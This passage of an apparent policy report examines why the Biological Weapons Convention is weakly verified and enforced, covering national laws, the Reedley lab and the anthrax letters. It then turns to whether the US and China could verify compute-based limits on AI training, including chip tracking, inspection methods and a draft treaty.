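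In October a Russian diplomat told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that Russia's questions still had no clear answer, and cited Gabbard in support, according to the state outlet Sputnik.

### Present-day accusations

The United States publishes a yearly report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises, and its findings on the BWC have become harsher. The 2012 edition called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticised this vagueness as damaging to American security. In 2018 Russia was the only country with an entry under the BWC. The next edition added China, Iran and North Korea, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

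By April 2024 the report had concluded that Russia and North Korea had active offensive programmes, according to an article by the journalist Richard Stone in Science, republished as Portside's *Sunday Science*. The April 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), again has entries on all four countries. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes its finding on North Korea, and The Washington Times (2025) summarises its findings on China. All four governments reject the accusations.

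| Country | American finding, 2024–25 | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It has an offensive programme | It is modernising laboratories to defend against biological weapons |
| North Korea | It has a "dedicated, national-level" offensive programme | It opposes biological weapons, as a party to the BWC |
| China | Its military does research with possible weapons uses, and it has disclosed too little about past weapons | It complies, and the United States is the country with questions to answer |
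| Iran | Some of its research raises doubts about compliance | It does not seek biological weapons |

Stone reports that China broke off talks in 2019 when American defence officials raised concerns about Chinese military research, and that Chinese officials made a counter-accusation in 2020 that the US Army had released the COVID-19 virus in Asia.

The American report is one government's judgement of its rivals. The State Department writes it using intelligence from other American agencies, with the agreement of the director of national intelligence (U.S. State Department, 2024). Readers outside the government can see the conclusions but very little of the evidence, a complaint made in the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. Andrew Weber, who led American efforts to dismantle a Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, told Stone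 that there was "no uncertainty" about the findings on Russia and North Korea, and that a large amount of secret intelligence supported them.

The United States has a mixed record in accusing other states of biological weapons violations. It was correct about Sverdlovsk, wrong about Iraq in 2002, and probably wrong in 1981 when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of toxin attacks in South-East Asia. Its officials sounded confident in all three cases. In 2019 UNIDIR found no independently verified public report that any state was keeping an offensive programme.

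It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Russia is complying with the convention. Commercial satellite images from 2024 show large new buildings at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, including what looks like a high-containment laboratory. Soviet scientists made biological weapons there, and it is one of the military sites that the visits of the 1990s never included. Such a laboratory would be useful for weapons work, but also for the defensive research that Russia says it is doing.

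### Detection, punishment and the veto

People who worked in or close to the programmes did more to expose them than satellites did. Western governments suspected the Soviet Union within a year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak but did not grasp the scale of its programme until Pasechnik defected about a decade later. Iraq did not admit to its programme for four years, even with inspectors in the country. South Africa, another party to the treaty, ran a smaller programme in the 1980s, and most of what the public knows about it came out in hearings after apartheid ended. These programmes came to light after defeat in war, a defection or a change of regime, none of which a treaty can bring about.

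Slow detection would matter less if states faced severe consequences once they were caught. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring deters cheating because a state that is caught loses the benefits of the treaty, but only if the chance of detection is high enough relative to the temptation to cheat. The Soviet Union lost almost nothing when it was caught, so even a high chance of detection might not have deterred it.

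Only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions. Russia, China and the United States have the most capacity to build a large biological weapons programme, and each can veto Council action against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on settling it peacefully, which could include a vote to investigate, but permanent members have mostly ignored this rule.

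Much of the effect of the Security Council veto is to discourage governments from complaining at all. Iraq had no veto, and in 1991 no permanent member was willing to use one on its behalf.

The veto does not explain every failure to enforce the convention. Britain and the United States kept quiet about Pasechnik for political reasons, and would probably have done so even if the Soviet Union had had no veto. Russia's complaint in 2022 failed because it lacked votes. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told American senators that arms control needs verification, enforcement and the political will to deal with cheating. The Soviet case supports his point, since the British and American governments had the evidence by 1989 and chose not to use it publicly.

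The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at a member state's request, as happened in Syria in 2013. This doesn't require the Security Council's permission, so a veto can't block it. The power restores part of the role that the superpowers cut from the British draft of the BWC. It doesn't cover secret laboratories or stockpiles, and the council would still decide on any sanctions.

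In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states asked for a review of this mechanism, saying that its principles and procedures date from 1990, according to *Россия и еще 17 стран призвали ООН пересмотреть механизм расследования химатак* (Kazakov, 2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster. Science has advanced since then, but a review would also give governments that dislike independent investigations a chance to weaken the mechanism.

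### Has the taboo held?

Defenders of the BWC argue that it has succeeded where it matters most, because no state now claims a right to biological weapons. Most of the nine countries with nuclear weapons proudly say they have them, while countries that governments suspect of having germ weapons deny it. Sputnik reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, praised the BWC in September 2026 as the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, even while he accused others of secret military research. Stone concludes that the taboo against biological weapons may be the strongest safeguard there is.

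Having to deny a biological weapons programme makes it less useful and harder to run. A state can't deter its enemies with a weapon it says it doesn't have. It can't openly train troops to use the weapon, and it has to trust every scientist involved to keep the secret. A government that wanted to rebuild an arsenal openly would have to leave the treaty first, and no party has ever left.

Stone also credits the convention with the closure of more than 20 offensive programmes since 1975, but this is hard to reconcile with other counts. UNIDIR estimates that about 25 states have had a programme at some time in the past century. Germany, Japan, Britain, Canada, France and the United States had all ended theirs before the treaty took effect, and the United States believes that two are still running. That leaves at most about 17 states that could have closed programmes since 1975, and some of those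 may have done so because the weapons were disappointing, a conclusion Nixon's advisers had reached without any treaty.

The Soviet Union is the main difficulty for the argument that the norm against biological weapons restrains states. Its diplomats endorsed the ban at every conference while its weapons programme grew, so their public statements were not evidence of compliance. The taboo didn't stop Soviet leaders from building the weapons, but it did force them to hide the work, and it eventually made the programme embarrassing enough for Yeltsin to disown.

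False accusations may also weaken the taboo. A government that hears for years that its rivals are cheating, and has no way to check, could keep a secret programme of its own as insurance. Soviet officials seem to have reasoned in much this way about the United States after 1969, even though the American programme had closed.

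## Why do governments often fail to enforce the treaty on their own territory?

Governments often fail to enforce the BWC at home because enforcement requires a system of laws, licences and inspectors. Few governments treat building one as urgent, and nobody checks whether they have. Those that do build one still struggle to find small hidden laboratories, and a government that wants biological weapons won't enforce the treaty against itself.

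### What Article IV takes

Article IV obliges each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent banned work on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, but doesn't list those measures. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) points out that the duty falls on the state rather than on whichever government is in office. It therefore survives a change of government and covers private companies as well as official laboratories. The European Union has argued that the duty is one of result and not only of conduct, according to a University of Bradford briefing. On that reading, a party that passes a law hasn't met its duty if the law fails to prevent banned work.

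A guide to putting the treaty into practice, published by UNODA (2023), sets out what a government would need. For the private anthrax laboratory described at the start of this report, the main pieces are:

- A criminal offence. Review conferences have asked parties to make it cover their citizens' acts abroad, as Britain's Biological Weapons Act does.
- Licensing. The treaty's ban depends on purpose, so a prosecutor may have to prove what the director meant to do with the bacteria. It is much easier to prove that he kept them without a licence.
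- A register of laboratories and of the dangerous microbes they hold, so that officials know where to look.
- Export controls on microbes and on equipment such as fermenters, with checks on who will finally use them.
- An agency whose inspectors can enter buildings. Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 people, passed an Act in 2018 that lets inspectors enter places where they have good reason to think there are biological agents, question people and take samples.
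- Police, forensic laboratories and prosecutors who can build a case.

Prosecutions are rare even in countries that have had a law for decades. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974. According to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning, the first conviction under it came in November 2014, when a court jailed a London graphic designer for three years for acquiring abrin, a plant toxin. The gap could mean that violations were rare or that the authorities made little effort to find them.

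### How many governments have done it

VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft these laws, has surveyed such laws for years. Its 2016 report compared each country's laws with 95 criteria, according to UNODA's guide. The figures below are older and come from a statement that VERTIC (2012) made to the treaty's parties, but they show how many governments had adopted each measure.

| Measure in national law | Africa (46 states) | Eastern Europe (15) | All 141 states surveyed |
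|---|---|---|---|
| Crime to produce biological weapons | 6 (13%) | 14 (93%) | 51 (36%) |
| Crime to possess them | 6 (13%) | 9 (60%) | 42 (30%) |
| Licences for work with dangerous agents | 6 (13%) | 7 (47%) | 42 (30%) |
| A national licensing authority | 4 (9%) | 6 (40%) | 30 (21%) |
| Rules to account for stored agents | 0 | 2 (13%) | 9 (6%) |
| Physical protection of laboratories, with penalties | 0 | 1 (7%) | 6 (4%) |
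| Export controls on dangerous agents | 9 (20%) | 13 (87%) | 49 (35%) |
| A control list for dual-use equipment | 1 (2%) | 11 (73%) | 24 (17%) |

Governments in the survey were much more willing to ban weapons than to supervise laboratories. About a third had made it a crime to produce a biological weapon, but only one in sixteen required anyone to keep track of stored microbes. Even Eastern European countries, whose criminal laws and export controls looked excellent, did poorly on storage and physical protection. The survey included only nine countries from the group of Western and other states, so it provides little information about the countries with the most laboratories.

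UNIDIR and VERTIC have since built a public database of national measures, which covered 103 countries by June 2024. *Export Controls over Biological Weapons-Related Materials in Africa* (Walsh and Drobysz, 2024) uses it to examine the 25 African states with finished profiles. Of these, 80% required some kind of licence to export relevant items. This is a smaller improvement on 2012 than it seems, because many of the rules were in laws on health, the environment or genetically modified organisms, and covered only a few of the relevant items. Just under 40% of the states had a list of controlled items, and only two (8%) required a certificate naming the final user. VERTIC had also found two African countries with controls on final users in 2012, though in a larger sample.

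The Security Council's Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have laws of this kind, and a council committee charts each state's measures. Walsh and Drobysz report that the committee's 2022 review recorded African states as having 38% of the measures it looks for, up from 30% in 2016. These figures cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. At that pace, African states would reach 100% in the late 2060s. Across all states, the review recorded about 5% fewer border and export controls for biological materials than for nuclear and chemical ones. The committee has begun updating its charts for another full review in 2027, according to UNODA (2026).

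States have done better with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW (2022) reported that 158 of its 193 parties (82%) had passed laws implementing it, and that the laws of 122 (63%) covered all the measures the OPCW treats as a starting point. These numbers come from governments' own reports, but when a report looked inconsistent, OPCW staff read the laws and corrected the report.

The BWC's few officials in Geneva have no comparable job. According to CBW Events, governments also have less incentive to apply their laws rigorously when no international inspectors visit. The section on national implementation was the shortest in the working group's August 2025 draft, and it mostly encouraged parties to do more.

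### Laws that are missing, late or badly written

In some countries a treaty becomes part of national law on ratification, but in others, including Britain, judges can't apply it until parliament passes a statute. The difference matters less for the BWC because the treaty sets no penalties, so a court in any country would find it hard to convict someone under it. Almost every party therefore needs a statute, which has to compete with other bills for time in parliament.

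The United States joined the treaty in 1975, but Congress did not make biological weapons a federal crime until 1990. During those fifteen years, an American who made anthrax for a weapon might have broken other laws, but none written to implement the treaty. The government had the money and lawyers to act sooner, but it had closed its own weapons programme and didn't see private citizens as much of a threat.

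The 1990 law also did not make owning plague bacteria a crime in itself. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist connections, ordered three vials of the bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. Proving that he wanted a weapon would have been hard, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress tightened the rules on transfers in 1996 and on possession after the anthrax attacks of 2001. But in 2018 a federal judge threw out a charge of possessing the toxin ricin because a drafting error had left ricin outside the offence. Congress corrected the law the next year.

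Federal constitutions can also limit enforcement, because a national government may have no general power over crime or health. The leading American case, *Bond v. United States* (2014), arose under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. She spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed the chemicals and suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Local police did little, but postal inspectors filmed Bond and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon.

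The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that conviction. Six justices reasoned that U.S. states normally punish local assaults, and that Congress would have to say clearly if it meant to treat them as chemical weapons cases. Because it had not, they read the law as not covering Bond's conduct. The other three thought the law plainly covered her, but that Congress had no power to pass such a law merely because a treaty called for it. The majority did not overturn a 1920 precedent that gives Congress that power.

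The ruling has probably done little harm to either treaty. Negotiators were not worried about a poisoning over an affair, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an Ohio man's conviction for possessing ricin, which the court considered far more dangerous than anything Bond had used. A determined national government can also usually find a way around the limits of a federal system. Canada's constitution is stricter on paper, since a 1937 ruling stops the federal parliament from carrying out treaties on matters that belong to the provinces. Yet Canada has one of the broadest pathogen laws anywhere, requiring a licence for almost any laboratory, public or private, that works with germs capable of causing serious human disease.

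### Too few people to do the work

Passing a law is fairly cheap, especially with a model to copy, but running a system of licences and inspections costs money every year. South Africa has had a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction since 1993 and a council to apply it. In 2013 South Africa told the other BWC parties that the section of the council's secretariat that handled both the biological and chemical treaties had two people. UNODA's guide reprints this account as an example for other governments to learn from.

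VERTIC lists three reasons for slow progress on chemical weapons laws and thinks they apply equally to biological weapons laws. The duties are complicated, officials in countries with few relevant facilities doubt that all the measures concern them, and governments are unsure which approach suits their legal system. The doubt about relevance is understandable, since a health ministry that can't afford enough vaccines is unlikely to prioritize hiring inspectors for weapons the country has never made.

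Richer countries run short of inspectors too. Inspectors still compare inventories, access logs and equipment records largely by hand, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They visit only from time to time, and staff shortages, backlogs and travel problems delay those visits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several national regulators postponed many inspections.

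### Laboratories that nobody sees

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running from a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with material labelled as the agents of COVID-19, malaria, HIV and hepatitis, among other diseases. No federal or state agency had been supervising the laboratory.

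American federal law tracks a limited list of especially dangerous "select agents". The list omits many other disease-causing microbes, according to *Costa, Valadao Call for Passage of Public Health Lab Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the office of Jim Costa, a congressman who has sponsored a bill to close the gap. Under rules like Canada's, the laboratory would have been illegal from its first day, but someone would still have had to find it.

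The response was also confused. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) declined to test samples before local officials destroyed them, even after hearing of a label that read "Ebola". Han, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, reports that the CDC cited its protocol against testing unlabelled samples. The committee was looking for a Chinese government connection and had political reasons to make the episode sound alarming, but it was right that, without tests, nobody could establish how dangerous the laboratory had been.

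The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, was selling medical tests, and no one has shown that he was making weapons. As far as anyone knows, Reedley was not a breach of the BWC, but a weapons maker could have used the same warehouse. KVPR (2023), a local public radio station, reported that police arrested Zhu on suspicion of distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to federal agencies. In January 2026 police and the FBI raided a second unauthorised laboratory linked to him, in a Las Vegas neighbourhood, after several people had fallen ill. In May a court found him guilty on all 12 counts in the Reedley case. The judge put off sentencing in August to allow a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports another delay in October.

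The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo was led by Shoko Asahara, who preached that the end of the world was near. In 1990, its members drove around Tokyo spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin. In the summer of 1993, they pumped a slurry of anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Kameido, a crowded Tokyo district. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials took a sample of the fluid, but nobody suspected anthrax. Years later, scientists tested the sample and identified a strain used in animal vaccines, which is close to harmless. The authorities had not stopped the attacks, which failed because of the cult's own mistakes.

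Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, write that the attack underlined the need for suitable criminal laws, which some parties to the BWC still lacked. This argument fits sarin, because Japan had not yet ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and had no specific law against making nerve gas. It fits biological weapons less well, because Japan joined the BWC and made producing them a crime in 1982, and the cult broke that law for years without anyone noticing. Officials had little reason to enter the cult's building in Kameido and were wary of interfering with a registered religious group.

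The anthrax letters of 2001 are even harder to blame on a missing law or licence. Someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from, so some doubt remains. If the FBI was right, the culprit was an expert with permission to work with anthrax in a guarded laboratory whose work was legal, and an inspection the week before would probably have found nothing wrong.

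### When the government is the violator

All these measures depend on a government wanting to stop weapons work. No Soviet inspector could have closed Biopreparat, because the Soviet state ran it. South Africa's own military likewise ran Project Coast, the country's weapons programme in the 1980s.

A later government may find it difficult to punish those responsible. South African prosecutors put the head of Project Coast, the army doctor Wouter Basson, on trial for murder, fraud and drug offences. The judge threw out several charges because the alleged killings had taken place abroad, and in 2002 he acquitted Basson of the rest. South Africa's highest court ruled in 2005 that prosecutors could have brought the charges about killings abroad, but they never tried him again. Such difficulties are one practical reason why review conferences ask parties to write laws that also cover acts committed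 abroad.

### Is non-compliance mostly an accident?

The best-known account of why states fall short of their treaties is *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had worked in government. Downs and colleagues were responding to this account. The paper assumes that states generally mean to comply. A government helps write a treaty and can refuse to join, so the result usually suits it reasonably well. Once it has joined, following the rules saves it from recalculating its interests every time, and officials also feel that they ought to keep a legal promise.

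If that is so, most violations are not deliberate. Chayes and Chayes attribute them to ambiguous wording, which lets governments disagree honestly about their obligations; limited capacity to do what the treaty requires; and the time it takes to change a society or an economy. Their point about capacity fits Article IV well. Many modern treaties are meant to change what private people and companies do, and a government that signs in good faith may lack the scientists, officials and money to make that happen.

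On this "managerial" view, punishing violators is usually a waste of effort, and practical help works better. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can work without perfect compliance, as long as the overall level is acceptable. They say even security treaties, which one might expect to be stricter, tolerate some noncompliance.

The numbers on national laws seem to support them. In VERTIC's survey, 40 of the 46 African states had left the production of biological weapons legal, presumably not because they wanted to make any. Ambiguity probably played a part too, since a small country can't tell from the phrase "any necessary measures" whether it needs a register of laboratories.

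But incapacity explains less than it appears to. Niue passed a law with inspectors and search powers, while the United States took fifteen years to pass any law at all. The American government, and probably many others, could have acted but had more pressing things to do. Chayes and Chayes could call this incapacity too, since parliamentary time is scarce, but then almost any neglect would qualify. Downs and colleagues' rival view, that states readily sign treaties that demand little of them, explains the neglect at least as well. A government gives up almost nothing by accepting Article IV if nobody asks what it has done to carry it out.

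The managerial view also doesn't explain much about the attacks. Japan and the United States understood the rules and were among the most capable states, but they failed to see what a few people were doing. Money and clear wording can reduce that problem but not remove it. The Soviet and South African programmes were deliberate. The managerial view therefore explains the largest number of shortfalls, but few of the cases in which somebody made a weapon.

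An acceptable level of compliance is also harder to define for germs than for most things treaties regulate. If 5% of factories ignore a limit on pollution, the air still gets cleaner, but one laboratory that ignores the ban on germ weapons could cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, even if all the others comply.

### What has helped

Resolution 1540 has probably done more to get countries to pass laws against biological weapons than any appeal from the BWC's own meetings. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) finds a clear increase in criminal laws against these weapons over 18 years, coinciding with the resolution. The 1540 Committee (2011) also reported that the number of countries with such laws had risen significantly since 2008. But the timing doesn't prove that the resolution caused the increase. The September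 11 attacks and the anthrax letters had frightened governments only a few years earlier, and many were rewriting their terrorism laws anyway.

Governments have also legislated out of fear. Japan passed a law against sarin about a month after the subway attack, and Congress acted after Harris ordered plague bacteria and again after the anthrax letters. After years of neglect, both governments responded within weeks or months. But laws written in a hurry tend to address only the most recent attack.

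Model laws and foreign advisers address the problems that Chayes and Chayes describe. VERTIC reviews draft laws and trains officials, and in March 2023 it published a model law for the BWC and Resolution 1540, according to an index kept by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Such help can save a small justice ministry months of work. But the published evidence mostly counts activities. In November 2025 the chair of the 1540 Committee reported that 39 states had submitted a total of 48 voluntary action plans, that 156 had named a contact person, and that the committee had visited four states to help with their plans. These figures don't show how many laws resulted or whether anyone applies them. Walsh and Drobysz found that laws written specially for the BWC often concentrate on crimes and leave out equipment, re-export and transit, so a country can adopt such a law and still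 have large gaps.

Peer review lets states look beyond the text of one another's laws. France proposed it in 2011, borrowing the idea from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that reviews countries' rules against money laundering. In *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, Espona (2024) examined the six reviews held between 2013 and 2022, including the laboratory visits in Germany and Georgia. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands assessed one another's yearly declarations and visited five facilities. Morocco showed visitors five institutions in Rabat and Casablanca. Espona finds that the reviews brought together ministries and scientists and helped officials share good practice. She reports the main criticism, that the host chooses the subject, the guests and what they may see. She also concludes that the lasting effect is unclear because the reviews included no way to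 measure it.

Only eight countries, about 4% of the BWC's parties, have hosted review visits. The Financial Action Task Force gets much better results, partly because it publishes lists of countries with weak rules, which makes banks reluctant to deal with them. The BWC adopted the Task Force's practice of visits but has no similar consequences for countries with weak rules.

Smith and colleagues suggest that AI could search a laboratory's inventories and equipment logs for anomalies between inspections, as drug manufacturers already do to catch production faults. This could help a two-person office decide which laboratory to visit first. But AI can only search the records of laboratories that officials know about, and nobody in government had records from the warehouse in Reedley.

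## Would rival powers accept limits on AI, and could they check them?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has accepted a binding limit on it. They could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, because these need big data centres full of specialised chips. A limit strict enough to stop AI from becoming more capable would be much harder to check, and the two governments don't yet agree that they need one.

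### Talks without limits

The current US-China talks on AI came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the US at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

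Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

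An incident channel could help if, for example, a company's AI agent broke into a foreign network and that country's government took it for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what either country may build.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), published on 11 November, reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed the launch of the dialogue. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen,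 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). I found no later agreement, though the two presidents also plan to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

The Shenzhen understanding is a rule about behaviour, which is what Vaynman and Volpe recommend when a technology is too hard to inspect. However, this behaviour is also hard to observe. Other countries can see a missile strike but can't tell whether an officer chose the target or just approved whatever the software suggested.

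### The pessimistic forecast

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI because any sign of its purpose will be hidden in the software. Inspectors would therefore need access to the inner workings of each system. But AI will be part of so many weapons and products that a government showing inspectors one system could reveal weaknesses in many others. This would put AI in the dead zone, with other technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

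Their dataset can't test this forecast directly because it leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, and most military uses of AI are of that kind, so the forecast is an extrapolation from 24 other technologies. States may also have more to gain from limiting AI than from limiting an enabling technology like electricity, if governments come to see the most capable systems as dangerous in themselves.

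The forecast is most convincing for a treaty that bans military uses of AI and permits civilian ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about weapons in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They think detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI would face severe political obstacles in such sensitive areas, but that states could verify some agreements about what happens in data centres.

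A limit on the size of training runs would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would only need to know how much computing was used to train a model, not what the model was for. Nuclear inspectors similarly measure plutonium instead of searching for bomb designs. The drawback is that such a limit would also restrict civilian AI, which a ban on military uses would not.

### Counting chips instead of reading code

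Developers train an AI model by performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a large amount of data. Specialists measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Someone can copy the training code or the finished model and send it abroad in minutes, but the chips that do the arithmetic are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled.

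*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three advantages of regulating compute: large training runs use a lot of electricity, sellers can deny chips to a buyer, and computing operations can be counted. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, adds that developers will probably rely on compute even more as AI systems become more capable.

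The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to print them. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

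How easily an outsider could find a data centre depends on its size. The table combines estimates by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, with the time each cluster would need for two sizes of training run. Cluster sizes are in Nvidia H100 chips. The training times are extrapolated from the researchers' calculation for 16 chips, assuming that the chips run at half their peak speed and that larger clusters lose no efficiency.

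| Number of H100 chips | Could others find it? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably, by intelligence services | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be fairly easy to check from outside. A state that wanted to break it within a few months would need around 10,000 chips, and foreign intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to check, because a state could break it in less than two weeks with 1,000 chips, which might go unnoticed. Many models already exceed that lower limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

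The limits that restrict the least are the easiest to check. A treaty with a low limit would require governments to search their own territory for small clusters, and would need a way to stop them from deliberately searching badly.

### How inspectors could check a training run

Any treaty would probably begin with declarations, in which each state lists its large data centres and chips and announces big training runs in advance. Declarations are easy to introduce, but if nobody checks them, they have the same weakness as the BWC's yearly forms. Ansari finds that the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 American order (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers to report their own computing, with no independent technical check.

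States could use their own intelligence to check the declarations. Satellites can detect construction and waste heat, and analysts can study electricity use and chip sales. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for finding large clusters. But power monitoring alone can't distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation, and nobody has published its false-alarm rate.

Inspectors on site could count chips, install cameras and measure the traffic between machines. They could also allow only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running a finished one, so the chips could still answer users' questions but would be of little use for large-scale training. Software can also help to recognise training from its pattern of power and network use. It was 95% accurate in tests on cooperative data centres, but researchers haven't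 systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

Records stored on the chips could reduce the need for visits. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its owner can access them through the chip's internal software, so a government could probably falsify them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip.

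Ansari rates counting operations on the chip as still needing research. He cites an estimate that developing the technology would take 18 months to four years, and deploying it widely another four years. Work begun now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about adding devices to existing chips, which they think could take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until the devices were installed, they would have inspectors stay on site or have the chips switched off.

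The hardest check is confirming what a training run did. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, repeat the work and see whether they get the next saved copy. If a developer lied about 5% of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 60 randomly chosen ones would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. This test would not detect a second run on undeclared chips, so it works only together with the other checks.

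Repeating the work could also give away the developer's methods. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. Computers in the separate centre could process confidential information and release only the answer required under the treaty. Cryptographers hope to let a developer prove that it followed the rules without revealing anything else, but Ansari puts this among the least mature methods.

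In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from the United States, China and Europe, divide verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It is encouraging that American and Chinese researchers could agree on a list of what to develop. But Ansari finds that the checks a treaty would need most are the least ready, and I see nothing in the newer paper that overturns this.

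### A complete draft treaty

A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues contains a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They define this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think current development methods would probably produce systems that nobody could control, so their draft would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

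The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be allowed without it. Developers could also continue training an existing model with up to 10²³ FLOP. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research into better training methods.

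An Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, would be in charge. Under it, a technical body with a director-general would run the treaty day to day.

| Power | Who would hold it | Type of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor data centres and chip factories | The technical body, alongside American and Chinese inspectors | Partly delegated |
| Decide which research is forbidden | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Delegated, with a veto |
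| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | Negotiated |
| Pause a run that looks dangerous | The technical body, subject to a veto | Delegated, with a veto |
| Change the limits on training | The director-general for 30 days, then both powers | Briefly delegated, then negotiated |
| Punish a violator | Member states | Negotiated |

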